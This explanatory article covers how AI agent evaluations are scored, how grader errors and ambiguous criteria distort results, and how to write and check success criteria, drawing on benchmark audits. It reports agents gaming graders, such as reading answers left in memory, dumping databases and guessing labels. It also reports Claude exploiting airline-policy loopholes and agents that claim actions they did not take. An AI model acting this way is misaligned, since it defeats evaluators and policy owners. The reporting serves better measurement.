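# Success criteria and measurement noise in evaluations of AI agents

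## How an agent evaluation produces a score, and how the score can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a booking system, to carry out a job on its own over many steps. In an evaluation, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and its score is the share of attempts judged successful. Developers use these scores to choose between models and to decide whether a product change helped.

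Suppose one agent scores 57 percent and another 53. The first may be better at the work, which is the signal the evaluation was built to find. It may also have been lucky, or the grading method may have suited its style of answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises engineers in its conclusion to write unambiguous success criteria and to keep revising an evaluation to raise its signal-to-noise ratio. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the guide on 9 January 2026.

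### From instruction to score

A task is one test with a fixed instruction, a fixed environment and a success criterion, the rule that determines which outcomes count as success. In each task of CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark of scientific reproducibility, the agent receives the code and data behind a published paper. It must get the code running and answer questions about the results. One task is to reproduce an AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.

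*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this task by GPT-5.4 working inside Codex CLI, a command-line coding tool. The paper's program crashed because the path to its folder was too long for the connections between its parallel worker processes. The agent traced the crash to the path length, set the number of workers to zero and ran the program to the end.

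That attempt is one trial. Codex CLI is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. The model produces only text, so when it requests to run a script, the harness executes the command and returns the output. The transcript is the full record of the trial, here 69 messages. The outcome is the state the agent leaves behind, which here is an answer but can also be files or database records. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent, which may end its transcript by saying the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The grader is the code, model or person that applies the success criterion to the trial. For CORE-Bench, it is a script that compares the agent's answers with the accepted ones.

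The same model failed the same task in another harness, CORE-Agent, which the benchmark's developers had built. The links to the data pointed to a folder that did not exist. The agent searched the web for the paper's published results instead of repairing the links, and submitted an AUC from a different experiment. A score depends on both the model and the harness, including the harness's version. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40 percent more accurate under one release of Codex CLI than under a later one.

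A suite is the set of tasks whose results go into one score, and a run is one pass through the suite with one trial per task. If the agent's chance of success on task *i* is *p*ᵢ, its pass@1 is the average of *p*ᵢ over all tasks, which is the probability that a single trial on a randomly chosen task succeeds. A run doesn't reveal *p*ᵢ. It records a 1 for success or a 0 for failure on each task, and the score, which is the average of these results, estimates pass@1.

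### Why an agent is harder to grade than an answer

Grading a multiple-choice question only requires comparing the chosen letter with the correct one. An agent, however, takes dozens of steps, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. If each of twenty steps succeeded 98 percent of the time and the agent could not correct mistakes, it would complete the task about 67 percent of the time. Agents do correct their mistakes, so a grader that stopped at the first error would fail many trials in which the agent went on to complete the task.

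Agents also change their environment, so the grader has to inspect the right parts of the final state. Time limits and leftover files can affect the score too. In one trial of the AUC task, Claude Opus 4.6 computed the correct value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the harness collected the answer. The trial counts as a failure, but whether it should count as one depends on whether the evaluation was meant to measure speed.

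Agents also solve tasks in ways the evaluation's designers did not foresee. On another CORE-Bench task, an agent could not install a required software package, so it wrote a small substitute that defined the single component the program needed, and got the right answer. A grader that checked for the expected installation steps would have rejected good work. A grader can also give undeserved credit. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours, without reproducing anything. Anthropic reports a case that is harder to classify, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was given a flight-booking problem from the benchmark τ²-bench. It found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but failed the task as written.

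*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the requirement into two conditions. The first, task validity, is that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The guessed label violates this condition. The second, outcome validity, is that a positive verdict means the task was solved. A test suite that passes faulty code violates this one.

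### Noise and bias

Noise is random variation in a score from one run of an evaluation to the next. A model's output varies between trials, so an agent may solve a task on one trial and fail it on another. For *n* independent trials with success rate *p*, the observed rate has a standard error, or typical distance from *p*, of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is near one half, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for 100 trials and half a point for 10,000.

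Bias is an error that stays the same however often an evaluation is repeated. Zhu and colleagues found an example in the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid changes, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned only empty responses still passed these tasks. It scored 38 percent, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Because the empty responses never vary, repeating the evaluation would give the same undeserved score.

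Agreement between graders doesn't protect against a misleading score either. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted input. In one of his examples, a language model plays the customer, and agents' success rates changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model was used. Repeated runs with the same simulated customer will never reveal this bias. Varying the customer model across runs turns the bias into visible noise, which more trials can then reduce.

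### How grader errors shrink a difference

A grader can err in two directions. A false acceptance passes an outcome that is not a success, and a false rejection fails an outcome that is. Let *p* be the true success rate, *a* the share of failures that the grader accepts and *r* the share of successes that it rejects. Observed passes are the true successes that survive grading plus the failures that slip through:

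observed rate = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *r* − *a*)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same linear relation and calls it classical. The relation comes from the statistics of imperfect medical tests. When we subtract the observed rates of two agents with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the added term *a* cancels, and the observed difference is (*p*₂ − *p*₁)(1 − *r* − *a*).

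If *a* is 5 percent and *r* is 15 percent, the factor is 0.80. True rates of 60 and 65 percent then appear as 53 and 57 percent, so a five-point gap shrinks to four points. The number of trials needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the evaluator needs 1/0.80², or about 1.56, times as many trials if the random variation per trial stays the same. The variation rises slightly because 53 and 57 percent are closer to one half than the true rates are, which brings the multiple to about 1.65.

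With the same error rates, an agent that succeeded every time would score only 85 percent, so an apparent limit of the agent may be a limit of the grader. At a true success rate of 25 percent, the two errors cancel and the score is exactly right, but differences around that rate still appear a fifth too small. A grader that gets the average right may therefore still be poor at comparing agents.

All this assumes that errors are independent from trial to trial and equally frequent for both agents. Errors that cluster in particular tasks are not independent. Each task then shrinks the difference between the agents by its own factor, and if the agents differ most on the faulty tasks, the difference shrinks more than the average error rates imply.

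Grading errors do more damage when their rates differ between agents, because they can then reverse the ranking. Suppose *a* is 5 percent for both agents, but the grader rejects 15 percent of the better agent's successes and only 5 percent of the weaker agent's. The better agent, with a true success rate of 65 percent, still scores 57 percent, while the weaker one, with a true rate of 60 percent, now scores 59 percent. Running more trials would make this wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

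*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two language models graded the answers that two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower with one grader and 11.5 points lower with the other. The factor 1 − *r* − *a* was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's, so the verdicts on Gemma's answers had almost nothing to do with correctness.

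A grader can have good overall accuracy and still have this problem. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) studied an automatic grader that flagged unsupported claims in responses to different prompts. Its F₁, a common summary of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.916 across all prompts, but it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 percent of the responses that had no unsupported claims, depending on the prompt. One apparent effect of 9.3 points fell to 2.3 when a separate language model labelled the same cases as a reference, though that model could also be wrong. Crayton traces the algebra to 1954 work on misclassification in epidemiology. Evaluators can estimate *a* and *r* from a sample of carefully checked trials, but to compare agents they need separate estimates for each one.

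Whether a rejection is an error depends on the success criterion. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology, Claude Opus 5 came seventh with a score of 0.406, largely because its files broke the required format on three tasks. On one task it had renamed columns, and the grading program treated the data as missing. Without those three tasks it came second, at 0.455 against 0.458 for the leader. *BixBench3* counts the failures as the agent's own, since the instructions specified the column names and most other models followed them. That is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure following instructions as well as biology, but the second ranking is more useful to a reader interested only in the biology.

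### The CORE-Bench case

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard rose from 42 to 95 percent within about a week, although the model had not changed. According to Anthropic's summary, a researcher at the company found rigid grading that penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", ambiguous instructions, and tasks with random results that could not be reproduced exactly. The higher score came after these problems were repaired and the model was moved to a less constrained harness. Because the harness also changed, the two scores do not show how much of the increase came from better grading.

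The CORE-Bench team kept the steps separate. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reports that the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, instead of CORE-Agent. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Harness and grading | Score | Tasks passed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 | |
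| Claude Code, original grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 | +35.6 points |
| Claude Code, corrected grading and tasks | 95.5% | 42 of 44 | +17.7 points |

Taken in this order, the harness accounts for two thirds of the rise, and the repairs to grading and tasks for one third.

The repairs affected nine tasks. When the team built the benchmark, they ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any number inside a 95 percent prediction interval around the three results. Because the interval's width depends on how much the results vary, it shrank to a single point when all three were identical, and a tiny difference in a late decimal place counted as a failure. Other questions had more than one valid reading. The team checked the agent's answers on eight tasks by hand and marked them correct, and they removed the ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

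These faults did little harm earlier, when the best agents scored around 20 percent. A grader can falsely reject only a success, so if it rejects a share *r* of successes, an agent with a true success rate of *p* loses *r* × *p*. When *r* is 15 percent, an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time loses 3 points, and one that succeeds 95 percent of the time loses about 14. Kapoor concludes that the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark need checking by hand, since grading bugs keep many of them unsolved.

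The harness effect varied by model, so one could not correct for it by subtracting a constant from every score. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44 to 62 percent and Sonnet 4 from 33 to 47, but Opus 4.1 scored lower with it, at 42 percent rather than 51. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists a single run for each of these entries, and Opus 4.1's drop of four tasks out of 45 could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 16 tasks that Opus 4.5 gained. Kapoor was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which help weaker models, may have hindered a stronger one.

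Later work by Nadgir and colleagues casts doubt on both shares. They reviewed the transcripts and found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks: seven had grading errors, four could not be solved or had no stable answer, three had faulty questions and one had a wrong reference answer. They also found 20 tasks in which an agent could take the answer from an existing file or guess it easily. Such faults raise scores, and reviewing failed trials cannot reveal them, so the 95 percent may also be too high.

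On the corrected suite of 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1 percent with CORE-Agent and 89.7 percent with Claude Code, a gap of three tasks, down from sixteen. The two settings differed in more than the harness, because the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code and had much less time per task there. Many of the tasks had also changed. Still, the smaller gap suggests that part of the apparent harness effect in December came from how CORE-Agent interacted with the faulty tasks. The split of two thirds to one third might have been different if the team had made the repairs first.

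## Writing a success criterion that two experts would apply alike

Several CORE-Bench questions had more than one valid reading, so an agent could do the work correctly and still fail. Anthropic suggests a test that can catch such questions before any agent attempts them. Two subject experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on the same outcome, and they should be able to pass the task themselves. If they disagree or can't pass it, the task needs more work.

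### Running the test and scoring agreement

An evaluator collects sample outcomes, perhaps 50, and gives two experts the instruction, the success criterion and the state the agent left for each one. Neither expert sees the other's verdicts or the grader's. Both record a pass or a fail for each outcome and note which words in the criterion they relied on. Most suites have a separate criterion for every task, so the 50 outcomes might come from 25 tasks, with one apparent success and one near miss from each. Outcomes from real trials are better than invented ones. Microsoft's *Building AX evals that actually work* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, recommends real output for a similar check because agents do things no author expects, such as splitting one file into three.

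The share of outcomes on which the experts agree can look better than it is, because two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each expert kept the same pass rate but assigned verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

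Suppose the experts agree on 45 of 50 outcomes and each passes about 80 percent. By chance, both would pass an outcome 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time and both would fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. (With five disagreements the experts cannot both pass exactly 40 outcomes. If one passes 40 and the other 39, kappa changes by about 0.01.)

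The same 90 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 if each expert passed half the outcomes, but only 0.44 if each passed 90 percent. A sample of easy successes is therefore a poor test of the criterion, and kappas from samples with different pass rates are hard to compare. The estimate also has a standard error of approximately √(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ)/*n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ), which is 0.13 here, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.43 to 0.95. Fifty outcomes are enough to detect a bad criterion but too few to distinguish a decent one from an excellent one.

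The five disagreements are more useful than the coefficient. Any verdict on a disputed outcome contradicts one of the experts, so no grader can average less than 5 percent disagreement with the pair. The experts should discuss the five outcomes together and find out why they disagreed on each. If one expert made a mistake, the criterion doesn't need to change. If the criterion doesn't cover the case, or the experts interpreted a word differently, the evaluator rewrites the criterion and repeats the test on new outcomes, since the experts will remember how they settled the old ones.

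Microsoft's example of a bad criterion requires code to use "proper error handling", which two reviewers could interpret differently. The rewritten version requires the program to catch errors on every call to an external service, retry after network errors at growing intervals, and pass application errors on with their original codes. Microsoft also recommends a third verdict, "skipped", for checks that don't apply. A check that passwords stay out of error messages has no sensible answer for a program without passwords, and reviewers forced to choose will choose differently.

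### Comparing what the instruction permits with what the grader accepts

A clear criterion can still contradict the instruction. Comparing the outcomes the instruction permits with those the grader accepts helps reveal such conflicts, because the two sets should be identical.

A grader may accept too few of the solutions that the task allows. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found this problem where a task asked for a script without naming a file path but the tests assumed a particular one. As Anthropic notes, an agent could write a working script, save it somewhere else and fail despite following the instructions.

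Sometimes the instruction and the grader differ on a single value. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, had several tasks that asked the agent to reach a stated score, while the grader required it to exceed that score. If the stated score was 0.90, an agent that followed the instruction might well stop at exactly 0.90 and be rejected. Anthropic reports that Claude models lost credit this way, while models that ignored the stated goal scored better. The false rejections thus fell mostly on agents that followed the instruction, and such uneven errors can reverse a ranking. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reports that it redefined 40 of its 170 tasks and removed 15 others, generally because of confusing descriptions, opportunities to cheat or scoring errors.

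The grader may also accept wrong outcomes. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route passes. A grader can also accept wrong outcomes and reject correct ones at the same time. If this grader also required one spelling of each place name, it would pass the driving route and fail a correct walking route with an abbreviated street name. If the reference answer is wrong, the grader may reject every correct outcome. When the instruction asks for something impossible, the criterion has to define success as recognising and reporting the problem.

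Zhu and colleagues place this comparison in a longer chain, where each arrow means "if and only if":

target capability ⟺ task success ⟺ positive verdict

The left-hand equivalence is task validity and the right-hand one is outcome validity. Since outcome validity is an equivalence, rejecting a correct outcome violates it just as accepting an incorrect one does. Real tasks only approximate the chain, because a capable agent sometimes makes mistakes.

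Comparing the two sets tests only outcome validity. In KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write programs for graphics processors, the evaluation left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. The resulting output satisfied the instruction and the grader accepted it, so the sets matched, but the evaluation lacked task validity because an agent could pass without showing that it could write the program.

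The missing file path could be a fault in the task or in the grader. If success means a script in the expected place, the task is invalid because even a capable agent cannot know where that is, and naming the path in the instruction would fix it. If any working script counts as success, the task is fine and the grader is wrong, which can be fixed by having it look for the script wherever it is. Zhu and colleagues recommend specifying required answer formats in the task description, and they treat a failure to follow a specified format as a true failure.

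### Rewriting the refund task

Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. An evaluator can apply this rule by listing every check and noting where the agent could learn of each requirement.

In an invented task, a shop's customer-service agent is given the instruction "Refund this customer's order", and the criterion is "The agent handles the refund correctly." The customer has two orders on file. She is complaining about order 1042, which was a $60 kettle and a $30 toaster, plus $8 for shipping, paid by card. One expert might pass a refund of $90, and another might insist on $98, which includes shipping. The checks below are loosely adapted from an illustrative refund task in Anthropic's guide.

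| The grader checks | Where the agent can learn it | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The refund is for order 1042 | Unclear, as there are two orders | Name the order |
| The refund is $98 | Unclear, as "refund" may exclude shipping | Add "in full, including shipping" |
| The money goes to the original card | The shop's refund policy | None |
| The agent verifies the customer's identity first | The shop's refund policy | None |
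| The support ticket is closed | Nowhere | Add to the instruction |
| The conversation takes at most ten turns | Nowhere | Drop the check and report the number of turns separately |

A requirement doesn't have to appear in the instruction itself. An employee would look up the refund policy, and an agent can do the same if the policy is in the environment and the instruction makes clear that it applies. The revised instruction reads: "Refund order 1042 in full, including shipping. Follow the refund policy, and close the ticket when you have finished." A trial passes if all of these hold at the end:

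- Completed refunds for order 1042 total $98.00, all to the original card.
- The log shows a successful identity check before the first refund.
- The ticket is closed.
- No other order, payment or customer record has changed.

The wording of messages, the number of turns and the number of refund transactions do not affect the verdict.

Next, the author of the task produces a reference solution, by carrying out the refund or writing a program that does, and runs the grader on the result. A pass proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts at least one right answer. To test whether it accepts others, someone else has to attempt the task from the instruction alone. Suppose the first draft of the criterion required a single refund of $98, as in the author's own solution. A colleague refunds $90 for the goods and then $8 for shipping. The customer has all her money back, but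 the grader rejects the outcome, so the author changes the criterion to check the total refunded. The author could easily have missed this problem, because authors already know what they meant when they read their own instructions.

*OSWORLD 2.0* did this for all 108 of its tasks. Two people independently completed each task and checked whether its instruction was solvable and whether the scoring captured the intended outcome. Several AI agents then attempted it, which revealed solutions the task's author had not thought of. *OSWORLD 2.0* revised a task whenever these attempts exposed a disagreement, and removed it if it stayed ambiguous. This is slow, because the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. For short tasks like the refund, one colleague's attempt takes a few minutes.

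Microsoft warns against putting the scoring rubric in the agent's prompt, because the agent will then tailor its work to the rubric. This is compatible with Anthropic's rule as long as the instruction includes the requirements but not the tests. For example, the agent needs to know that the refund includes shipping, but not which database field the grader will read.

### How ambiguity becomes noise

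If the evaluator had not added "including shipping", an agent that handles the database perfectly might refund $98 in half of its trials and $90 in the other half. If the grader accepts only $98, the agent's success rate is 0.5. The variance of a pass-or-fail result with success rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, so the task adds as much random variation as a single task can. The task also can't show which agent is more capable among those that can carry out either refund, because the result depends only on how each happened to read the instruction.

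The task still shows differences between less reliable agents, but it halves them. If one agent completes whichever refund it attempts 90 percent of the time and another does so 80 percent of the time, they score 45 and 40 percent on this task.

Suppose those two agents would truly succeed 90 and 80 percent of the time on a suite of 50 tasks, with one trial per task. If every task is clear, the expected difference is 10 points, with a standard error of 7.1. If ten of the tasks have two readings, like the refund, the expected difference falls to 9 points and the standard error rises to 7.7. The evaluator would need about 47 percent more trials to restore the original ratio of signal to noise. Deleting the ten tasks would be better than keeping them, because the remaining 40 would have an expected difference of 10 points and a standard error of 7.9, which is a better ratio from fewer trials.

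An agent may also choose the same interpretation in every trial. It then always passes or always fails, and repeated trials cannot reveal the bias caused by the ambiguity.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) produced both effects on purpose in *AM-Bench*. They wrote 48 tasks with complete instructions, then made six versions of each in which part of the goal, the context or the rules was vague or missing. The grader applied the complete specification to every version. For example, one task asked for the number of lines in a file. Its vague version asked the agent to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, but only the line count passed. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 trials.

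The agents were less consistent with vague goals than with complete instructions. The share of three-trial groups with mixed results, meaning one or two successes, was 29 percent with vague goals and 18 percent with complete instructions. The change in the average success rate does not explain this difference, since the average with complete instructions (76.5 percent) was about as far from 100 percent as the average with vague goals (25.0 percent) was from 0.

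When the request left out a rule altogether, agents completed the work in 77.5 percent of trials but succeeded in none, because every completed trial broke the omitted rule. In a scheduling task, the request even told agents to use any "readiness or validation material" that seemed useful, and the grader failed those that opened it. Two experts who had read only the request would not have failed them. These results had no noise, and someone who looked only at the scores might conclude that the agents could not follow rules.

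A missing detail may cause consistent failure more often than mixed results. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details at a time from 13 simulated office tasks, which produced 233 incomplete versions, and ran an agent several times on each. The agent always failed on 146 versions and had mixed results on 54. It reliably worked out what was missing on 15, and the other 18 had become different but valid tasks. These proportions do not carry over to ordinary instructions, because the researchers chose details that seemed important and hard to guess. But they suggest that an evaluator who looks for ambiguity only in tasks with mixed results will miss most of it.

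Vague wording did more harm than deletion. One task specified the exact shade of blue for a spreadsheet's header cells, and the researchers could delete this detail or replace it with "a specific shade of blue". The agent always failed on 173 versions when details were made vague, compared with 146 when they were deleted. Pu and colleagues think vague phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas a missing detail may be easier to notice.

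### The airline case

In the flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the ambiguity was in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report published with the model, the policy prohibited changes to basic economy reservations, and the grader expected the agent to refuse them. Claude found that it could get around the rule by cancelling the reservation and making a new one, or by upgrading the passenger to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changing the flight. In its reasoning, Claude described a death in one customer's family as heartbreaking.

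Anthropic's evaluation guide calls this a better solution for the user. The system card is more cautious and acknowledges that the model's behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. Two experts could easily disagree in the same way. One would pass the outcome because each step complied with the policy as written, and the other would fail it because the airline plainly meant to prevent such changes. It is therefore hard to say that either the agent or the grader was wrong.

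The evaluator has to decide what the policy is meant to prevent and say so in the policy. When Anthropic reworded the policy to rule out any path to a changed flight, Claude stopped using the loopholes.

The faults also hid a large difference between models. On the original airline tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 percent. After Anthropic corrected the tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 87.8 percent and Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4 percent. The corrections also covered other setup and grading faults, so how much of the change came from closing the loopholes is unknown.

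### Should tasks be as vague as real requests?

People rarely write instructions as complete as the revised refund task. They forget details or assume the other person knows them. An evaluation made only of precise tasks may therefore measure a skill that users seldom need, and fail to measure how well an agent works out what someone wants.

The *AM-Bench* results support this objection. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates when instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth on average when information was vague or missing. A buyer who relied on results from tasks with complete instructions might choose the wrong model for vague requests.

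However, that second ranking depends heavily on how the grader treated questions. Nobody answered when an agent asked for clarification, so a sensible question usually led to a failure and a lucky guess to a pass. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of every trial that contained a question with the same agent's average on the complete version. Success on tasks with a missing goal rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. NullClaw, the harness whose agents asked most often, went from 2.3 points behind the Codex harness to 6.4 points ahead. The choice of criterion matters more when a request is vague, because the evaluator has to decide whether to count asking as a success, a failure or an intermediate step.

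The instruction can be vague as long as the criterion is precise. Suppose the request is again "Refund this customer's order", and the records don't show which of the two orders she means. The criterion can require the agent to ask before it moves any money, and then to refund the order that a simulated customer names. If the shop leaves shipping charges to the agent's discretion, the grader can accept either $90 or $98. Two experts could easily apply either rule.

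Several benchmarks already let agents ask clarifying questions. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts and answers questions about them. *ClarEval* (2026) makes clear programming problems ambiguous and measures how well agents infer the intent, ask about technical details and avoid wasting the user's time. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) separately measures whether an agent notices that information is missing, asks a useful question and uses the answer.

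Agents can solve many more tasks with incomplete instructions when they are able to ask questions. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user on 100 such tasks. The share solved at least once in three trials rose from 47 to 78 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 42 to 74 percent for GPT-5.2. Both had solved all the tasks when the instructions were complete.

GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97 percent of its trials, although earlier trials had shown that agents could infer the missing detail in 20 of the 100 tasks. If a suite rewards every question, an agent that always asks will score well. *Ambig-SWE* found that models struggle to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones, and *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result. A suite that rewards asking should therefore also include the complete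 version of each task and penalize needless questions on it.

A needless question is harder to define. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions, which improved its partial-credit score by 25.6 points. When they told it that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124, which improved the score by 16.7 points. Which behaviour was better depends on how valuable the executive's time is, which the study does not specify. Two experts would probably disagree unless the task stated how much an interruption would burden the user, and adding that information again makes the task more precise.

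Whether a question is necessary also depends on the agent. In one set of software tasks, Pu and colleagues had classified 31 incomplete versions as unsolvable without the missing information, because agents had failed them in every trial. Sonnet 4.5 later solved 45 percent of these at least once without asking anything. A criterion that required a question would have failed those solutions, so the criterion should usually let the agent either ask or find the answer itself. But if neither the request nor the environment hints at a rule, an agent has no reason to ask about it, and an expert cannot fairly fail it for not asking.

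Accepting several results works only when someone can define the limits of what is acceptable, which no one can do for a request such as "make this report more persuasive". *OSWORLD 2.0* tightened the instruction or removed the task when the valid outputs could not be bounded. That makes the verdicts more reliable, but it excludes a kind of work that people give to agents. Experts may disagree about the quality of such work even when they understand the request in the same way, and rewording the criterion will not settle that disagreement. An evaluator who keeps these tasks should publish the level of agreement between experts next to the score, so that readers can see how much of a difference between two agents might depend on whose judgement the grader follows.

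## Checking the outcome with code

After settling the criterion for the refund task, the evaluator writes a grader that applies it. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it can determine the verdict, because code is fast, cheap and easy to debug. Code also tends to give the same verdict every time, but it is easy to mistake that consistency for accuracy. Caban points out that when a benchmark scores with a single fixed rule, there is no second rater, so nobody knows how reliable the rule is.

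Experts can act as the second rater. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review transcripts from two benchmarks that rely mainly on code graders. The experts disagreed with the grader on 40 of 200 tasks in BFCL v4, which tests calls to software functions, and on 11 of 112 retail tasks in τ²-bench.

Zhu and colleagues based their 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist on known faults. Ten items concern tasks (labelled T), 20 concern outcomes (O) and 13 concern reporting (R). Most of the O items apply to one of three kinds of automatic check.

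### Matching text and numbers

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Whole-string matching requires the two to be identical, so it tests format as well as content. If the reference is "$98.00", the grader rejects "98 dollars". Under items O.a.1 and O.a.2, graders should allow for equivalent expressions and extra words, and under O.h.1, the task should state any format the grader needs.

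Substring matching passes any response that contains the reference. A grader that searches for "98" would pass "I refunded $980" and "I could not refund the $98", a negation of the kind covered by item O.b.1. An agent can also pass by listing every possible answer (O.b.2) or guessing a short one (O.b.3). An agent could pass 2 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6 percent of its retail tasks by replying with the whole database.

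Neither method can make up for a wrong reference. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every expected change to the database and correctly answered $708. The grader failed it because the response did not contain "1628", a total that included the flights she had just cancelled.

A grader that checks numbers needs a tolerance. A common rule accepts an answer *x* when |*x* − *y*| ≤ *r*|*y*|, where *y* is the reference and *r* is the relative tolerance. With *r* at 0.01 percent, the grader would have accepted CORE-Bench's "96.12" for 96.124991. With *r* at 1 percent, it would accept anything from about 95.2 to 97.1, which might include the result of training the wrong model. The tolerance has to be larger than rounding and legitimate variation but smaller than the error a plausible mistake would cause. If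 no such value exists, the grader can't use the number to tell whether the work was done correctly.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of data pipelines, shows how many small repairs a matching grader may need. The new grader treats "true" and 1 as equal, allows for rounding, converts percentages and decimals to one format, accepts different ways of writing a missing value, and ignores the order of rows unless the task specifies one. Pairs of experts agreed on the correct interpretation of 30 columns only 57.8 percent of the time, so the benchmark's developers deleted those columns and kept the other 2,464.

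### Running tests on a program

When the agent's job is to write code, the grader can run it. Unit tests check individual functions on chosen inputs, and end-to-end tests operate the whole program as a user would. Fuzz tests compare the program with a reference program on many randomly generated inputs. All of these tests show only how the program behaves on the inputs tried, so most false acceptances come from an input that nobody tried. False rejections come from tests that fail at random or require a detail the instruction didn't specify.

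One task in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, was to fix a plotting library that mishandled missing data. One agent's patch dropped missing values from each column separately, which works only when *x* and *y* are missing from the same rows. The test covered only that case, so the patch passed. Audits have since found many similar gaps in SWE-bench's tests. Item O.d.1 calls for people to verify the tests, and O.d.2 calls for an objective measure of test quality, such as the share of the code that the tests execute.

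KernelBench's fuzz tests varied the numbers in the input but never its shape or its layout in memory, so they passed programs that would break on other inputs (O.e.1 and O.e.2). The output of some functions also barely depended on the random numbers (O.e.3). One of them returns *x* − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every *x* lies between 0 and 1, the answer is always 0, so a program that returns 0 without reading its input will pass.

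End-to-end tests should exercise every relevant part of the program (O.f.1) and give repeatable results (O.f.2). SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, used fixed time limits in its tests, so correct code could fail on a slow computer.

### Comparing final states

Many agents change records or files, so the grader can compare their final state with the expected one. This verifies what the agent did, regardless of what it claims.

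A comparison that includes irrelevant details rejects correct work. In a set of 50 BFCL tasks, 20 of 25 failures were graded as state mismatches. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that in some of these cases the agent had omitted a required action, while in others it had left harmless differences in punctuation or in irrelevant fields. Item O.g.1 requires the reference to include every state that a successful agent could produce. *SENTINEL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents, compared 2,572 failed banking trials with the reference solutions, field by field. In some tasks the reference depended on a choice that the bank's policy and the customer's request left open, so even a correct agent could fail.

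A comparison that covers too little of the state can miss damage. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, checked only the parts of the state relevant to each task, so an agent could do the job, delete an unrelated file and still pass. Under item O.g.2, graders should therefore check irrelevant state too. Under item O.g.3, the expected state should be one that an agent can't reach trivially. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred her to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the grader found the database unchanged and didn't require the return.

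The environment also has to record the changes the agent makes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) reports that in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with medical records, the agent receives confirmation of a change even though no record has changed. The grader scores the agent's message because there is no final state to check.

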